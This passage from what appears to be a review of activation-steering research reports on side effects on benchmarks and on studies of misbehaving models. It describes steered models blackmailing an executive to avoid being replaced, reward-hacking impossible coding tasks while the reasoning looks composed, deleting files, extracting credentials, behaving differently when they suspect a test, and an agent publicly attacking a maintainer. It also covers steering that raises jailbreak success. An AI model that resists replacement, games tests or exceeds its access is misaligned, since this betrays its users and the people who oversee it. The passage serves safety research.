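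Clamping the feature had the effect O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but with serious side effects. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts on Wild Guard by about 5 percentage points, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The system prompt protected the model from multi-turn attacks at least as well as the clamp did and didn't reduce its abilities, although it caused even more refusals of harmless questions on XSTest.

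O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain its lower exam scores. Accuracy fell in every area of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model chose option C far more often than any other. To test whether only the refusal feature had this effect, they turned up a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could lower the scores even more, and in one answer the steered model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusals on Wild Guard from 60% to 80% and lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

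Phi-3 Mini therefore had no range in which clamping this feature reliably changed its text without harming its benchmark scores. In early trials its text mostly began to change at clamps above 10, and at 10 it had already lost 10 points on MMLU. The experiment shows that a range found on one model cannot serve as a general safety margin. It does not refute Anthropic's result for Claude 3 Sonnet, because it used a far smaller autoencoder, with 24,576 features, on an early layer. O'Brien and colleagues thought a larger autoencoder with finer-grained features might allow more precise steering.

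### A narrow range for the Eiffel Tower

An attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on the open model Llama 3.1 8B used a middle-layer feature that was active on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. The best steering strength was about half the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded activation. At much lower strengths the replies did not mention the tower, and at higher ones they became strings such as a repeated letter E. Strengths of 5 to 10 times the recorded maximum, which had worked in Claude 3 Sonnet, almost always produced gibberish.

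The best strength also changed with the question, as the mathematical analysis predicts. When the model was asked who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure with the strength set to 8, and produced gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, its answer showed no obvious influence from the steering at 8, but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

A test on 400 instructions used the best compromise. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero, was 0.44 for the steered model. An unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply scored 1.67. Clamping the feature made the steered model mention the tower more reliably than adding a constant did, without further harm, and a penalty on repeated words restored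 some fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, was only slightly better than steering one.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

Instructions are the natural baseline because anyone can write one without access to the model's activations. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool chooses several features and sets their activations. The researchers tested 14 requests, from "professional" to "misleading", on 171 MMLU questions that the models answered after reasoning in writing. Another language model scored each reply out of 5 for behaviour (how well it met the request) and for coherence.

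| Measure | Llama 8B, instruction | Llama 8B, Auto Steer | Llama 70B, instruction | Llama 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.25% | 46.28% | 86.88% | 73.42% |
| Coherence | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Behaviour | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |

Without the instructions, the two models scored 64.1% and 85.5%, so the instructions did not lower their accuracy. Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the instructions did, but it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the smaller model and about 13 in the larger one.

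Accuracy varied widely around this average, depending on the request. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, whereas steering it to be funny reduced accuracy to 32.2%. Steering it to be "educational and accessible" reduced accuracy to 24.7%, the lowest of any request. The same requests did no comparable harm when given as written instructions, so the damage seems to come from the way the tool changed the activations. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark it with the required tag.

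Incoherent replies were more often wrong, but the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3 in both models, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. A developer who checks only that steered text still reads well will therefore miss many of the errors.

Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the tool's default strength, so their results are what a customer would have got without adjusting anything. A weaker setting might have kept more of the accuracy, so the results cannot show that the trade-off is "fundamental", as they call it.

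In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built difference vectors for 50 behaviours, steered Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. As the coefficient rose, the target trait became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate value and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This does not contradict the theorem that the target concept never becomes less likely, because the theorem concerns the probability of words. A judge needs sentences to recognise an extravert or a pirate, and a heavily steered model no longer writes them.

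The comparison with prompting depended on the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that steering can change a model's manner but cannot supply the facts needed for an impersonation. This is plausible, although they steered only one layer, and another might work better for the harder cases.

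They also report that scores for hallucination (inventing facts) were more than 60 points higher under steering than under prompting, which they regard as a safety risk. Part of this difference may come from general damage to the model, since incoherent output can also contain false statements, which a judge could easily count as hallucination. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44 under steering and about 80 under prompting, while coherence averaged 49 under steering and about 88 under prompting. If those averages include the highest coefficients, they overstate the loss at a well-chosen setting.

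*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 23 methods on two Gemma models. For each method with a strength setting, the researchers varied that setting and plotted how clearly the replies expressed the concept against an average of eleven side effects, including changes in MMLU, mathematics, BBQ and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals). Side effects generally grew as the concept became stronger. No form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored prompt without also causing greater side effects overall.

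The strongest steering method expressed concepts more fully than the prompt, and some methods scored higher than the prompt on individual measures of ability. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering. The average gives all eleven side effects equal weight, which would not suit a developer who cares mostly about one of them.

### Refinements that lose less

Defenders of steering can reasonably object that many of these experiments used crude vectors or poorly chosen settings, and better ones do improve the results. AxBench, a widely cited benchmark from 2025, ranked sparse autoencoder features among the least effective ways to steer, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports much stronger results for feature steering in a different set-up. The paper still describes the technique as "controlled damage" to the model, and therefore less useful in production.

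Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, combined difference vectors with autoencoder features. They ran desired and undesired texts through an autoencoder and took the difference between the average feature activations of the two sets. They removed features that are active on a lot of text or respond mainly to the start of a document, and kept the one to eight strongest that remained. They then computed a steering vector predicted to activate those features in the right proportions.

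The score for steered text is a behaviour score multiplied by a coherence score, both between 0 and 1, so a method cannot score well by sacrificing one for the other. The table gives averages over nine targets, including anger, praise and weddings.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Single autoencoder feature | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Difference vector | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Vector aimed at one feature | 0.37 | 0.35 |
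| Feature-guided vector | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On the smaller model, the new method more than tripled the score of a single feature and was best on eight of the nine targets. Its advantage was smaller and less consistent on the larger model.

The refinement did not raise the strength at which abilities began to decline. Soo and colleagues measured MMLU on the smaller model and found that all four methods stayed close to the original accuracy below a scale of 50 and declined sharply between 50 and 150. At higher scales accuracy approached zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. In an example from the same model, the "optimal" scale for the love vector, which gave the best short samples, was 80, already in the range where accuracy declined. The samples were only 33 tokens long, too short to show whether the text would keep its quality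 over a full reply.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports smaller losses on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. With its most robust method, the MMLU score stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score across the full range of coefficients. Another method steers only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. When the target was honesty, this method lowered the score by 16 points, because neutral exam text also fell on the wrong side and was steered unnecessarily. The rule for when to steer can therefore affect the score as much as the steering strength does.

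Weak steering sometimes improves a model. Yang and colleagues found that steering weakly along certain directions raised scores on abilities unrelated to the target, and that steering the opposite way removed or reversed the gain. The effect of a random disturbance would not depend on the sign, so these concepts must share something with the abilities that improved. The result also supports the exception to the theory's pessimistic predictions, which is that a model with systematic errors can improve.

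Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turned the search for a safe factor into an explicit procedure. It starts with a limit ε on the accuracy a developer is willing to lose, then chooses the factor α that changes the target behaviour most, subject to

min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

Here L_k(α) is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy on benchmark k (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval), and the minimum is taken over MMLU and two tests of science knowledge and common sense. Raj then fixed the factor and retested it on new questions. Raj steered seven behaviours both up and down in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases.

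| Accuracy limit | Cases with a usable factor | Cases that also passed the retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

A setting passed if it kept its effect on behaviour and stayed within the accuracy limit. Most failures at the strictest limit were on accuracy, and Raj notes that sampling noise may account for some of them. On new questions, the chosen settings raised or lowered the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect came from the direction of the chosen vectors and not simply from disturbing the model.

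Moderate steering with a small measured loss is therefore possible, at least on these models. But the best layer and factor differed between models and behaviours, and about a quarter of the settings chosen under the 3-point limit failed on new questions. A developer has to find the range again for each model and behaviour, and check it on data not used to choose it.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

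Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on benchmarks that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. With only 64 questions per model, the decrease was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is better evidence than any single result.

Steering may reduce scores on written mathematics more than on multiple-choice exams, because a ten-step solution fails if any step is wrong, whereas an exam answer can depend on a single token. If steering lowered the reliability of each step from 99% to 97%, the chance of a faultless solution would drop from about 90% to 74%. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) accordingly uses GSM8K as its main test of ability and keeps MMLU, which it calls "dose-blind", only as a contrast. But MMLU was the most sensitive of three benchmarks in the experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, so no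 single benchmark can be trusted to give early warning.

Multiple-choice results can also be misleading about the intended effect. Raj had another model rate free-text replies from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours, with the same settings. Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) changed as intended, from 2.29 unsteered to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, so the vector that had reduced it on two-option questions increased it in written replies. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, at least one reply was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, a problem that a test reading only the answer letter cannot detect.

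The opinion tests have the same weakness. A model that has to choose between two statements about abortion cannot decline, qualify its answer or ask what the user wants to know. The 50-point shift that Anthropic measured shows that steering changed which statement Claude 3 Sonnet picked, but not whether the steered model would have raised the subject unprompted or argued for that view in an ordinary conversation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks answers to a moral questionnaire and MMLU scores as the steering strength changes, but it does not test how the model behaves outside such tests either.

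A set of benchmarks also covers only the side effects that its designers thought of. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though strengthening the second weakened the first. The paper also presents a method for predicting these effects before steering the model, which could help a developer decide what to test.

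Some of the effects that ability benchmarks miss are serious. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on a test of general knowledge by less than 5%, but made attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeed more often. A developer who looked only at the ability scores would have judged those vectors harmless.

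## Simulated situations: how turned-up concepts change choices and conduct

To study how turning up a concept changes a model's conduct, researchers put the model in a simulated job with tools, such as an email account and a code repository, and a problem that gives it a motive to misuse them. They count how often it tries to solve the problem in a harmful way, with and without the concept turned up. Exams and opinion questions don't measure this, because they only record which option the model picks.

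The most detailed experiments of this kind concern emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later Anthropic model than Claude 3 Sonnet. They then tested whether steering the model along those directions changes its preferences and its behaviour under pressure. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that depend on such directions and resemble those of a person feeling an emotion. The term leaves open whether the model feels anything.

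### Emotion vectors from 205,200 stories

Like those in earlier work, the vectors are differences of averages, but they are computed from far more text. For each of the 171 emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. As in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, they then subtracted the mean over all the emotions to get a first version of the vector for each emotion e, written vₑ.

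This difference could still contain things that have nothing to do with emotion. To remove some of them, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, along which activity varied most. They stopped when these directions covered half of the variance, and subtracted the part of vₑ that lay along them:

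vₑ − Σ (vₑ · uₖ) uₖ

The resulting vectors passed several checks. When a user claimed to have taken the painkiller Tylenol, raising the stated dose to a dangerous level made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active, though nothing else in the prompt changed. The "desperate" vector directly raised the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The "calm" vector raised the score of "relax" and lowered that of "desperate", so turning calm up also pushes the model away from desperation.

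Without steering, these vectors are active only where the emotion matters to the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Steering throughout a task therefore sustains activity that would normally come and go.

### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested choices between 64 activities, from appealing ones such as "be trusted with something important to someone" to repugnant ones such as helping to defraud elderly people. The model chose between every two activities in both orders, 4,032 comparisons in all. From these choices the researchers computed Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that leads another by D points wins the comparison with probability

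1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

They then steered 32 of the activities and left the other 32 as controls. They added an emotion vector in the middle layers, only on the tokens that named a steered activity, at a strength of 0.5 (half the typical length of the residual stream vector). The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities were equally likely to be chosen before steering, those shifts would change the steered activity's probability from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

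The more closely an emotion vector's natural activity had tracked the model's preferences, the larger its effect when steered (a correlation of 0.85 across 35 vectors). This is good evidence that the vectors causally affect stated preferences. The effect was still modest compared with the model's strongest aversions. Without steering, the fraud was rated 583 and formatting spreadsheets 1,374. Adding the average 212 points to the fraud's rating would raise the chance of the model choosing it over the spreadsheets from about 1% to about 3%.

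The steering was also applied to the words of the option, so it may have worked by changing how the model interpreted the activity, much as adding the word "blissful" to the prompt might have done. The experiment also measured only a multiple-choice answer between A and B.

### Blackmail and the effect of anger

Anthropic's summary of its study *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting the "calm"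 vector produced especially extreme text, including a statement in capitals that the choice was blackmail or death.

According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. That rise is a roughly ninefold increase in the odds of blackmail. If steering adds to the log-odds here, as Bigelow and colleagues found on much simpler questions, the same steering would raise the rate only to about 8% in a model that blackmails in 1% of runs. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails in these tests, so the rise of 50 percentage points can't be used to predict how steering would affect it.

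Moderate steering towards anger raised the rate of blackmail. At high strengths the rate fell, because the model instead exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its own leverage. A safety test that counted only blackmail would have recorded this fall as an improvement, even though the model's conduct had become more reckless.

The probability of "sad" also rises and then falls in the mathematical analysis, and an act more typical of anger may likewise replace blackmail. This is only an analogy, since the formula covers a single next word and the choice to send an email takes hundreds of words. But it suggests that such a reversal need not mean the model has broken down.

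The everyday meaning of a concept can be a poor guide to what its vector does. Turning "nervous" down increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests that this may have removed the model's hesitation. Adding calm reduced blackmail, although we would normally expect a less nervous person to be calmer.

### Cheating without visible signs

A second set of tests gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that could sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the program satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. In unsteered runs, the activity of the "desperate" vector rose after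 each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed.

Steering showed that the link was causal. Adding "desperate" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" increased cheating as much as adding "desperate" did, and the text showed obvious emotion, such as outbursts in capitals and the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" When "desperate" was added, the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no visible emotion.

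Steering changed what the model did while its writing still looked normal, which matters more for choosing a scaling factor than the size of the effect. A reviewer who read the model's reasoning for signs of agitation would have caught the runs with calm turned down but missed some of those with desperation turned up. The tests would also have passed, so only someone who examined the code would have found the problem.

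### What more calm does in other tasks

Anthropic suggests, based on these results, that "upweighting representations of calm" could make a model less likely to cheat in its code. The steering experiments support this for tasks like the ones tested. But all of those tasks were impossible, so the experiments do not show what extra calm would do on a difficult but solvable task, where a model should keep trying. The suggestion is also partly about what to teach the model, while the experiments changed activations at run time and did not test training.

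The larger difficulty is that calm may affect other kinds of misconduct differently. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reported experiments on destructive actions in programming sessions. These actions included deleting files without being asked to, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. The researchers cut off real sessions from inside the company just before such an action and had the model continue under different kinds of steering.

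| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | less | more |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | more | fewer |
| Traits of careful thinking, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | more | fewer |

Anthropic found the results for emotions somewhat unexpected. It tentatively suggests that positive emotions lead the model to act immediately, whereas negative ones lead it to deliberate first. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps, which fits the same pattern.

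The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because they involve different vectors and different models: "calm" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and "peaceful" and "relaxed" in Claude Mythos Preview. A model may need less pressure to succeed on an impossible task and more hesitation before a dangerous command. But a developer who turned up a calm-like concept everywhere because it reduced cheating could increase the number of deleted files. The vectors for careful thinking look like better candidates for reducing deletions, although evidence from one kind of mistake would not justify turning them up everywhere either.

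### When more of a harmful concept leads to refusal

The same system card contains a second non-monotonic pattern. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature, but the environment lacked the necessary credentials. The model eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model proposed the extraction tools.

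Moderate positive steering with this feature suppressed the search for credentials, because the model more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also suppressed the search, but because the model never considered reading the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, moderate steering towards features for forbidden actions made the action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. All these effects occurred well below the strengths that make the text incoherent.

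Anthropic suspects that such features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. On this account, weak steering makes the idea more prominent, while strong steering triggers the model's trained refusal. The ten emotion vectors closest to the risky-code feature support this, as all were negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, the similarity was weak, with a cosine of only 0.13 for the top three. The explanation would also fit the case of Claude 3 Sonnet, which condemned itself when its hatred feature was clamped to a very high value.

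Models other than Anthropic's also show non-monotonic effects. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report them for emotion steering in reasoning, writing, safety and multi-step agent tasks. A developer therefore cannot assume that a strength halfway between two tested ones will produce intermediate behaviour. They also found that certain emotions improved both ability and safety.

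### A persona feature that misaligns GPT-4o

Concepts other than emotions can also have broad effects on conduct. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used steering to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. They trained versions of GPT-4o on thousands of incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained only on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

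The researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer, to find out what had changed inside the models. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad training, then steered with the top 1,000. They tested the effect on 44 open-ended questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

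Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most effective was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o, which had no bad training, produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down in the badly trained versions suppressed their misalignment. Seeing the effect in both directions and across several models is stronger evidence of a causal role than seeing it only in the original model. The researchers kept the steering weak enough that most answers remained coherent.

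The other nine labels are less alarming. Six concern sarcasm, including satire, scathing reviews and understatement. The remaining three are conflict in fiction, miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative. A developer who turned up first-person narrative to give a model a more personal style would probably not expect harmful advice. These features were selected by a search for misalignment, so the result does not imply that style features usually have such effects, but it does show that features with innocuous labels can have them.

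The type of harm also differed between features, which a single misalignment score does not show. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas the sarcasm and satire feature could cause factual errors.

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was also useful as a warning sign. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code returned a misaligned model almost entirely to normal. The researchers call their investigation relatively straightforward because they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, a grader could easily detect it, and the bad training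 had been brief.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) later extended the result beyond autoencoder features. It used steering vectors made by subtracting a model's original activations from those of its fine-tuned version. These vectors alone made models misbehave across a broad range of areas unrelated to the fine-tuning.

### Attempts to repeat the results on open models

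The emotion experiments on Claude used a model whose weights are not public, so they need to be repeated on other models to show whether the results generalise. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, rebuilt all 171 vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from a new set of 205,200 stories. The vectors were active on the expected kinds of text. For 139 of the 171 emotions, the vector's activity also correlated at least moderately, positively or negatively, with the model's preferences among the 64 activities.

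Steering, however, hardly changed those preferences. At the same nominal strength of 0.5, the "content" vector lowered the Elo scores of the steered activities by 4.6 points on average, and the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7. A 4.6-point loss lowers the probability of choosing an activity from 50% to 49.3%. Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. These tiny effects had a strong negative correlation (−0.96) with the natural correlations.

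Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, because positive emotions made the model reject unsafe activities more strongly and pulled the average down. This cannot fully explain the reversal, because in a smaller trial on the same model, with 30 emotions and fewer stories, all ten of the vectors checked worked in the expected direction. Hong also points out that Llama's Elo ratings covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but this is too small a difference to account for effects that were around 50 or more times smaller. The difference in method may also matter, since Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers, whereas Hong steered one layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Whatever the cause, a vector that predicts a model's choices well does not necessarily change them effectively.

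*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail scenario. The unsteered model blackmailed in 86% of runs. Adding "calm" lowered the rate to 82%, adding "desperate" raised it to 89%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 91%. The order is the same as in Claude, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them. If each rate came from 100 runs and the true rates were equal, a gap as large as the one between 82% and 91% would still appear about once in 16 comparisons. The high unsteered rate left little room for an increase, but "calm" lowered it by only 4 percentage points despite ample room for a decrease.

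Tests in simulated scenarios also need a control for the effect of adding any steering vector, whatever its direction. The blog post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from pairs of prompts, one saying that a script would check the answer and the other that a person would. Steering towards the script prompts made the model more likely to take violent actions in simulated scenarios. A reader of the post then repeated the tests and included, as a control, a random vector of the same length.

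| Harmful choice and strength | Automated-grader vector: subtracted / added | Random vector: subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, 0.1 | 54% / 88% | 66% / 72% |
| Murder, 0.3 | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% |
| Leaking, 0.1 | 72% / 88% | 78% / 62% |
| Leaking, 0.3 | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% |

At a strength of 0.1, the grader vector changed the murder rate by 34 points and the random vector changed it by 6. At 0.3, the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, close to the grader vector's 58. Random vectors had almost no effect in Raj's multiple-choice tests, but long scenarios seem more sensitive to disturbance. A large change in a harmful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the named concept caused it, unless several random vectors of the same size fail to produce a similar change.

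The grader vector's label is also uncertain, because the two kinds of prompt differed both in who judged the answer and in whether the judge rewarded correctness or overall quality. When the reader separated these two components, steering with either one still shifted the rate of violent choices.

### Do the vectors stand for emotions?

The vectors' names do not affect the steering results, but they do affect what a developer expects from the vectors. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People describe a situation with few options left as desperate, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters could track the lack of options. On this view, the vector is a proxy for the emotion, and steering with it works only when the emotion and the situation occur together.

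Peiris cites the composed cheating as evidence, because if desperation were driving the behaviour, more of it should have produced visibly desperate text. A simple emotional explanation also fits the Mythos results badly. Paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, both made the model more careful, as they might if each evoked a situation that calls for care. In another episode, the model attempted a proof that could not be completed. Activation of its "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach, while activation of "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

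The last example is weak evidence, because a person who wrongly believes that a proof is finished also feels satisfied. Peiris is more convincing in pointing out that a method based on 171 emotion words cannot detect anything outside them. The paper claims at one point that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour, but Anthropic reported the reverse. On either interpretation, steering with desperation caused more cheating.

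Peiris proposes a test that could separate the two accounts. In a few sessions, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid what they had done. The system card analyses these episodes with autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation but does not report emotion vectors for them. If the emotion vectors did not change while the concealment features were active, a monitor for desperation would miss this kind of misconduct, and turning up calm might not prevent it.

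The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object on different grounds. People interpret situations through their emotions, but emotions also change how people respond, by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and changing motivation. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence in Claude of the role in interpretation and little of the effect on responses, and conclude that the vectors are better described as representations of emotional concepts. The Mythos experiments may weaken this objection somewhat, because emotion vectors changed how often the model deliberated before acting, which is at least close to a change in the speed of decisions.

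### From staged scenarios to ordinary use

Staged scenarios can show that a vector causes a change in behaviour. If the prompt stays the same and only the vector changes, any difference in the blackmail rate beyond what random vectors produce is an effect of that vector. These scenarios also reveal failures no one had thought to look for, such as a model steered towards anger giving up its own leverage.

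These simulations are much less informative about how often such failures would happen in practice, because researchers design them to produce failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say they looked for situations in which leading models would behave badly, and refined the details against particular models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such rates, since a low rate may only mean that they did not find a version of the scenario that makes that model fail. The samples are also small, so a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

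Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case of this behaviour. A maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the scenario might be an evaluation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models almost never mention a test in scenarios of this kind, but that they may still act on a suspicion they do not express. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of its training. Better recognition of tests may therefore explain some of the difference between the early snapshot's 22% blackmail rate and the released model's much lower one.

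Steering could also affect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic turned down vectors for test awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, misbehaviour in simulated audits rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. An emotion vector might likewise change conduct partly by making a scenario seem more or less real. Experiments on calm or desperation would need to measure test awareness as well as conduct to rule this out.

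The tests on destructive actions avoid some of these problems because they begin with real programming sessions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of test awareness in about 0.3% of its turns in such sessions, compared with 7.6% in simulated audits. But the researchers selected sessions that had already led to a destructive action, and used an earlier version of the model that was more prone to such actions. To estimate what a turned-up concept would do in ordinary use, they would have to steer the model in a random sample of sessions, most of which contain no material for blackmail and no reason to cheat.

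## Safety audits: how harmless-looking concepts can weaken refusals

O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusal, but steering towards a concept unrelated to safety can also change how often a model refuses. Safety audits measure this side effect as harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Most also count false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, because a model that refused everything would have zero harmful compliance but would be useless.

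### Nine traits in six models

The March 2026 audit *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built difference vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They avoided traits explicitly linked to refusal. They steered with each vector at factors from −1.5 to 1.5 while the model answered 100 harmful requests, each given in a plain form and with two kinds of adversarial wording meant to get round refusals. Another language model judged the answers.

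Harmful compliance rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait, and both extremes occurred with adversarial wording. On plain requests the change was typically below 15 points, although an illustration in the paper shows steering alone raising compliance from 4% to 42% in one model. The table shows the average size of the change in points, whether up or down, across all traits and factors.

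| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial wording, type 1 | Adversarial wording, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

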